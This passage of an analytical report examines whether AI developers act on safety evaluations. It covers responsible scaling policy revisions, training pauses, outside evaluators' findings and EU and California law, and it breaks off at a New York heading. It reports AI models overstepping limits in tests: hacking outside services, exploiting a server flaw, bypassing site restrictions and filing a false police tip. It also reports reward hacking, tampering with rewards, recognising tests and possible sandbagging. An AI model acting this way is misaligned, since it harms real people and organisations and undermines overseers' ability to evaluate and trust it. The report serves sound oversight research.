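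OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. As a precaution, the company treated the system as having "high" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, which required stronger safeguards, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

The manageable cost of safeguards probably made this easier. Anthropic reported that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". A company can add a filter in response to weak evidence and still launch its product. Withholding the product on the same evidence would mean losing revenue and perhaps falling behind competitors. Neither company faced that choice in 2025.

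By November 2026 Anthropic was using its test results to decide who could have which version of a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The arrangement follows from findings like the one Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, which the company thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

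For biology, this division is consistent with Anthropic's policy, which allows trusted users exemptions from the filters. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic restricted dangerous hacking capabilities without a rule requiring it to. This is encouraging evidence of how the company behaves, but Anthropic could reverse the decision without departing from any threshold in its policy.

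### Pauses after tests went wrong

The most disruptive responses came in the summer of 2026, after models caused trouble outside their test environments. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

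OpenAI also paused parts of its work on a model called Astra, but said it would eventually release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

After Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, took on safeguards and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

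These cases differ from a high score on a biology test. The testers ran the models without their normal cyber safeguards to see what they could do, and one of the incidents involved an outside evaluator's badly configured environment, so some of the blame belongs to the people who set up the tests. But the incidents also showed something about the models' propensities that a score on a hacking exercise would not have, and they led both companies to interrupt training, as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed for sufficiently worrying results.

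It is less clear that either company followed a rule it had set in advance. Anthropic's criteria for letting teams return resemble such a rule, since they tied the end of the pause to a standard rather than a date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended that principle when she called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that the aim should be to give developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than to impose a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, also noted that nothing guarantees the companies will take that time, and that market pressure will partly decide how long such efforts last. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI.

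### Do companies act on outsiders' findings?

In all these cases, the companies were responding to tests that they had run themselves or arranged with an evaluator. The record for outside evaluations in general looks much weaker. Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed these down:

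| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under companies' own frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate response on public record | 154 |

The last figure is 86% of the significant-risk findings. A company counted as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said the finding was the reason for it. Governments also made little use of the findings. The researchers found some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding action.

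Companies probably acted on some of the 86% of findings that have no documented response, though nobody outside the companies can say how many. A company may fix a problem without crediting the people who found it, particularly if a public explanation would help attackers. It may also replace the model a few months later. Some of the documented responses to the other 25 findings may not have been effective.

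Companies can reasonably keep the technical details of a repair secret, but secrecy is a poor excuse for not acknowledging the finding. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the repair. Even requiring companies to reply to findings would make it possible to distinguish a company that quietly fixed a problem from one that did nothing.

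### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained the clearest promise by any company to stop work because of evaluation results. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, the largest of eight revisions in less than three years, removed that language.

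| Version | Date | Main changes to what follows from a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets capability levels and the safeguards each requires; promises a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a written case; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define tests one level ahead |
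| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; separates company plans from recommendations to the industry; adds regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
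| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a risk report |

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing alone. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

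Anthropic also gave practical reasons. The evaluations had not produced the clear results it had assumed in its original policy. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the biological question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by then. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result persuaded few people. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for higher levels. Researchers at RAND had described the highest of their security standards, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

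The ambiguity alone does not explain the change, because Anthropic had faced an ambiguous result in May 2025 and simply applied the safeguards. The old rule became a serious problem only when the next safeguards looked so expensive that a cautious reading of the evidence could have meant stopping. Williams and Freund describe the perverse incentive this created. If a company has to take very expensive measures once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a strong reason not to declare it.

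On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully do the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic no longer had to write the full safety case that the old threshold would have required, although its new risk reports might cover some of the same material.

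Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead will not have the same effect.

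Williams and Freund were less alarmed than other critics, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. The promise had also contained an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then either using the clause or falling behind.

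Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Some argued that it had been stronger than the company now suggested. Williams and Freund accept much of the first complaint, since many people had clearly understood the promise as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their own without adding anything in return.

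The critics seem right that something valuable was lost. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are moving fast and stopping is expensive, and Anthropic now says it can't promise unconditionally to pause in those circumstances. The old promise was always conditional, as its defence holds, but that mostly shows it was weaker than it seemed. Anthropic also signed the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. A policy that lets it proceed because rivals are taking similar risks is hard to reconcile with that pledge, unless Anthropic takes its rivals into account when defining "too high".

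Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force since July 2026, still requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and there is clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, Anthropic must delay until it can do the same. The policy requires no delay in a close race in which some developers are careless.

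Other changes, however, require Anthropic to explain more than the old policy did, which gives outsiders more to criticise. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely assesses its own progress.

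### A threshold met in November 2026

The first serious test of the new policy came within the year and concerned its threshold for automated research. An expected doubling in the pace of AI progress through automation can meet that threshold, even if Anthropic has not yet observed one. In its August risk report, the company estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of two. After reviewing the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

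The disagreement was narrow. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. A small change in method can move an estimate that close to the threshold across it.

On 10 November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It disclosed the decision in an amended filing for its sale of shares, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The filing did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected. METR had seen the forecasts but could not disclose them, because Anthropic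 had redacted them. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is compatible with the decision, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important fact that Anthropic considered the threshold met.

Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it, and a company that waits for proof may respond too late. Shevlane and colleagues wanted forecasts to inform training decisions for the same reason. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a test result.

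Under its plan for this threshold, Anthropic is to carry out ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its search for ways around its safeguards. It must report on this work and submit the reports to outside review, but the plan does not require it to stop training or releasing models while the work is unfinished. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers would make a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It does not commit to meeting that standard alone. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

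Less than three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In his explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

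Anthropic's training delay looks very much like the decision that Shevlane and colleagues wanted companies to make before training, when they compare the planned model with their existing safeguards. But no published result led to it, and no rule required it. It is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept a cost for safety, but only weak evidence that evaluations control its decisions. Less than two weeks before announcing the delay, the company had completed a record share sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford the cost better than most.

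Amodei now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, though he still regards a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic, his own company, had made a similar promise about its own models but withdrew it in February. He also described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about how close the race is, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait under its own policy.

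## Are evaluation results reliable enough to decide a release?

A bad evaluation result can be reason enough to stop a release, but a good one is rarely strong evidence that a release is safe. Anthropic gave unclear results as one reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. Shevlane and colleagues had expected such difficulties when they proposed these tests in 2023. They called evaluation "necessary but not sufficient" for dealing with extreme risks, and listed six limitations of evaluations and four ways in which running the tests or sharing the results could cause harm.

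### What testers miss

A model may have abilities that nobody finds until long after its release. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step, so tests at launch would have underestimated it. UK AISI admitted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as good a performance from a model as a well-motivated person could. It also found that a model's scores varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was weak evidence of low ability in the others.

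METR's evaluations can underestimate a model's abilities because they ignore people who tried a task and failed. METR rates a task's difficulty by the average time of the people who completed it, so a task that many people fail looks easier than it is, and a model gets too little credit for completing it. In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

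Testers can also miss a danger because they are looking for a different one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of hacking skill in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The most important finding was the model's willingness to go beyond the exercise, which it did in nine of 43 runs, taking actions that affected real people and organisations.

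In this exercise, the model misbehaved in 21% of runs. At that rate, an evaluator who stops after five runs has about a 31% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

### Models that recognise a test

By late 2025, models recognised some tests often enough to spoil the results, as Shevlane and colleagues had feared. Anthropic had been using three families of scenarios to see whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It withheld the full results from its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* because the model had often remarked, in all three, that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised tests without saying so. The company declined to treat the results as "representative of behavior in the real extreme situations", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

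This does not show that the model was hiding anything. The scenarios were unusual and similar to one another, and a model that recognizes them as tests might behave just as well in a real emergency. But Anthropic could no longer tell from the tests whether it would.

The corresponding worry with a capability test is that a model fails on purpose. METR looked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In the same review, METR also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

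The method works only if a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Developers try not to reward or punish the reasoning during training, because the model might learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had accidentally rewarded or punished the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. That has no direct bearing on METR's finding about GPT-5, which is another company's model, but it shows how easily a developer can damage one of the few available checks.

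Training can also improve a model's test results without improving the model. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. They suggested keeping some tests private so that developers could not train on them. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks.

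Anthropic later trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed cheating, to see how far such habits could spread. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result is worrying for evaluators because a model that will do almost anything for a high score may treat a safety test as another score to maximize.

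### What failures can rule out

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but testers have to check that nobody helped it, as a person did in the TaskRabbit episode, and that it had not memorised the answer. Showing that a model cannot do a task is much harder, because it might have succeeded on the next attempt.

If a model has a true chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt at a dangerous task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. For 300 failures in a row, it is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>.

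| True chance of success per attempt | Chance of 20 failures out of 20 | Chance of 300 failures out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 82% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% |

When a model fails every attempt at a task, statisticians commonly rule out any success rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 20 failures in 20 attempts rule out only success rates above about 14%, and 300 in 300 rule out rates above about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limits. On the same assumptions, GPT-4o's score of zero in 100 trials on OpenAI's replication tasks would rule out success rates above about 3%.

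A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time may still succeed too often. Over 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most where attempts are easy to repeat. A hacker can run a model against a target repeatedly, provided nobody notices, whereas each failed attempt to make a pathogen uses up time and materials.

The calculation also applies only to the model as tested. Another thousand attempts with the same set-up would not show what the model could do with better instructions or tools.

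Anthropic's search of its own records for harmful incidents shows the same weakness on a larger scale. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems without permission. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

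Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. This second search is much better evidence than the first that there were no others that serious, mostly because it covered many kinds of record that the first left out.

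### When a test becomes too easy

A test that a model mostly fails gives evaluators some idea of the limits of its ability. If the model passes nearly everything, they learn only that its ability is at least as great as the test can measure. Companies could once cite failed tests as evidence that a model was below a threshold. Without failed tests, they have to rely on expert opinion, trends and partial evidence, which led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

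Harder tests are expensive. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's collection. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. Those tasks might not stay hard for long, since Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on work with checkable answers.

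Measurements also become less stable near the top of a test's range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes the correction of a mistake in METR's statistical model, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected those of older models less. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that the rate of progress was fairly secure but the horizons themselves were not. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is awkward for safety frameworks, because their thresholds are usually levels of ability, and METR's data show the rate of improvement more reliably than the level.

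METR's November update tried to address this partly by adding open-ended tasks. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. The central question, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, is how far those gains carry over to work that is harder to check, such as choosing a new direction for research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but thought much more work was needed. Results from such tasks may be more relevant, but they depend on the opinions of the people who score them.

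The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling in the pace of progress, shows that a measurement can be too imprecise to establish whether a company has crossed an exact threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined the company's data in the autumn and estimated that capabilities were advancing about 1.9 times as fast as before. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could have been well short of its threshold or far past it.

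The choice of baseline for that comparison is also a matter of judgment. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and people can reasonably disagree about when that was. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

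### Outside evaluators and the evidence they need

Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside evaluators underdeveloped in 2023. The hundreds of reports in the Belfer Center study show that it has since grown. Access to evidence now seems at least as serious a problem as the number of evaluators.

To assess research at Anthropic, METR interviewed staff and saw internal data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check most of its reasons. METR added that much of the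 hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. Shevlane and colleagues had shared this concern, and it is legitimate, but it gives a company a respectable reason to withhold evidence that would let others challenge its decision.

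Evaluators also have little time. AISI's quickest automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and AISI warned that their accuracy was low. Its most thorough assessments, with expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. AISI also thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Companies and the public may still read one that way, and the 2023 list of limitations ends with excessive trust in test results.

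Outside evaluators are not always more careful than the companies. The four incidents Anthropic found in its records all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models may have explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems. Anthropic also accepted some of the blame, because it had monitored third-party evaluations less closely than most of its own work with AI agents.

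### When the test itself does harm

Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly run test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation, and that more ordinary harm was possible too, such as distress to the workers a model contacts. The ordinary kind has now happened repeatedly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

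- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and assessed the real-world impact as minimal.

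The best-known case occurred during a routine test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

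Anthropic did not discover the false tip until 28 September. The police learned of it from the company in October, then found it in their records, marked as spam and never passed on, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small partly because a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's safety measures caught the tip.

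In another case, Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool on a university's website and could not reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, spotted a flaw in the code and ran commands on the server. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. Evaluators often want persistence because a model that gives up easily may look less capable than it is, but persistence also makes the test riskier to run.

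Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It plans to restore access only when its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had already asked outside groups that test its unreleased models without full cyber safeguards to use sealed environments by default, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asked them to tell the model what it must not do, rather than what it supposedly cannot do.

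These precautions are sensible, and most have little downside for evaluators. Removing internet access has a larger downside because many users will connect the model to the internet. A test without it is less like real use, so a reassuring result is somewhat weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Do weak tests argue against fixed rules?

Anthropic has argued since 2024 that faults in evaluations count at least against rules tied to particular tests, and METR's correction of March 2026 illustrates the problem. If a company had set a limit on time horizons, a recent model could have been over the limit one day and under it the next because METR had corrected a statistical error. On this view, a company should weigh all the evidence and publish its reasoning, because people can take account of a test's faults when they aren't bound by a fixed score.

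Others reply that uncertainty is a reason to stop earlier. Blocking a harmless model costs its developer money and delays some benefits to users, while releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic could kill a great many people. A company that doesn't know exactly where the danger begins should therefore leave a wide margin, as the UK government recommended with its "buffer" thresholds and as Anthropic did until it dropped its sixfold margin. Someone with no stake in the launch should also judge whether that margin remains. After the October disclosures, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who formerly led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

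METR's November update put the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months, so an error by a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress. A company with a limit on time horizons would have to act that much earlier to be confident of acting in time. That is about three times the six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial". Few companies would accept such a wide margin while their competitors used narrower ones, which helps to explain why the argument about measurement so often turns into an argument about the race.

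Outside judges can remove the company's conflict of interest, which a published argument does little to address if the best evidence is redacted. But they would not remove the uncertainty. METR had deep access to Anthropic's data and still could not say with confidence which side of the threshold the company was on.

The case against fixed scores is convincing, but it doesn't apply to fixed rules that specify what happens when results are unclear. AISI has sketched such a rule for its own testing. A worrying or surprising result on a quick automated test leads to closer testing by people, and a worrying result there leads to a full investigation by experts. A false alarm on the quick test then adds another week or two of testing instead of cancelling the product. AISI also hopes to decide in advance which results would put a model over each threshold, and to revise those decisions as it learns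 more. The weak point is the quick test. AISI acknowledges that this test might miss a dangerous capability, and then the closer testing would never begin.

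## Do laws require a decision to follow from an evaluation?

The European Union comes closest to requiring a decision to follow from an evaluation. Companies that sign its code of practice commit to proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable, and EU officials can demand that a company withdraw a model. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but let each developer specify what happens after a bad result. A 2023 US federal order required only reports and lasted less than 15 months.

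### The executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies training the largest models to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the model weights and the red-teaming results. The order defined the models it covered partly by their potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. That July, companies had promised the White House only that they would work towards sharing such information.

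The order did not specify what evaluation result would be too dangerous, and it gave officials no new power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, so a duty created by one may not last.

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, roughly the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July 2023. Most state bills still use that threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026.

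### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European AI Office can extend them to smaller models.

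The Act gives few details about how to do any of this. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies them. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote both 2023 papers, was a vice-chair of one of the code's working groups. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the default way to show compliance with the Act.

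Like the American state laws, the code covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to CSIS, it also covers societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Europe therefore treats manipulation as a risk developers must manage, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025.

A company that signs the code decides whether to go ahead with a model in this way:

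1. For each main risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached.
2. It tests the model's capabilities and propensities with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for surprises.
3. It adds a safety margin, which allows for tests that underestimate the model and for safeguards that users get around.
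4. It continues to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.
5. If they are not, it withholds, restricts, withdraws or recalls the model as necessary, improves the safeguards and repeats the assessment.

This closely resembles the Seoul pledge but gives companies fewer ways to avoid the obligation. A Seoul signatory can define its thresholds entirely by the risk that remains after safeguards, while the code requires the tiers for the main risks to refer to capabilities. The company still chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable.

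The code makes it harder for a company to hide a poor decision from officials. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a report that justifies doing so and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company also gives the AI Office its unredacted framework.

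The code generally requires outside evaluators as well, but according to CSIS, a company can do without them if a similar model has already proved safe enough or if it can't find qualified ones. Industry representatives complained that even this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

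The European Commission, which enforces the Act, can evaluate a model itself and request that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses, or that breaks its other duties, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act deferred these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

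The power to demand a withdrawal is the closest equivalent in any of these laws to the bar that Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, so officials have to notice the danger and act on it, possibly after many people have started using the model.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that train models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million.

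The text of the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
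- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law's threshold of fifty people is far below the tens of thousands of deaths in the 2023 definition of extreme risk. But the law's definition is narrower in other ways. It leaves out political disruption, and its wording on cyberattacks seems to exclude a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge. Such help was one of the main worries behind the early tests.

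The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, applies mitigations, and uses outside assessors. It does not list any tests that the developer must run. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

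California requires the framework to explain how the company reviews these assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. Shevlane and colleagues had written that risk assessments should "inform (or bind)" such decisions, but the law requires only that they inform them. If a company's framework doesn't commit it to delaying release, the company can publish an alarming result and release the model on the same day.

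Only the state's attorney general can bring a case against a company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company with these duties.

### New York

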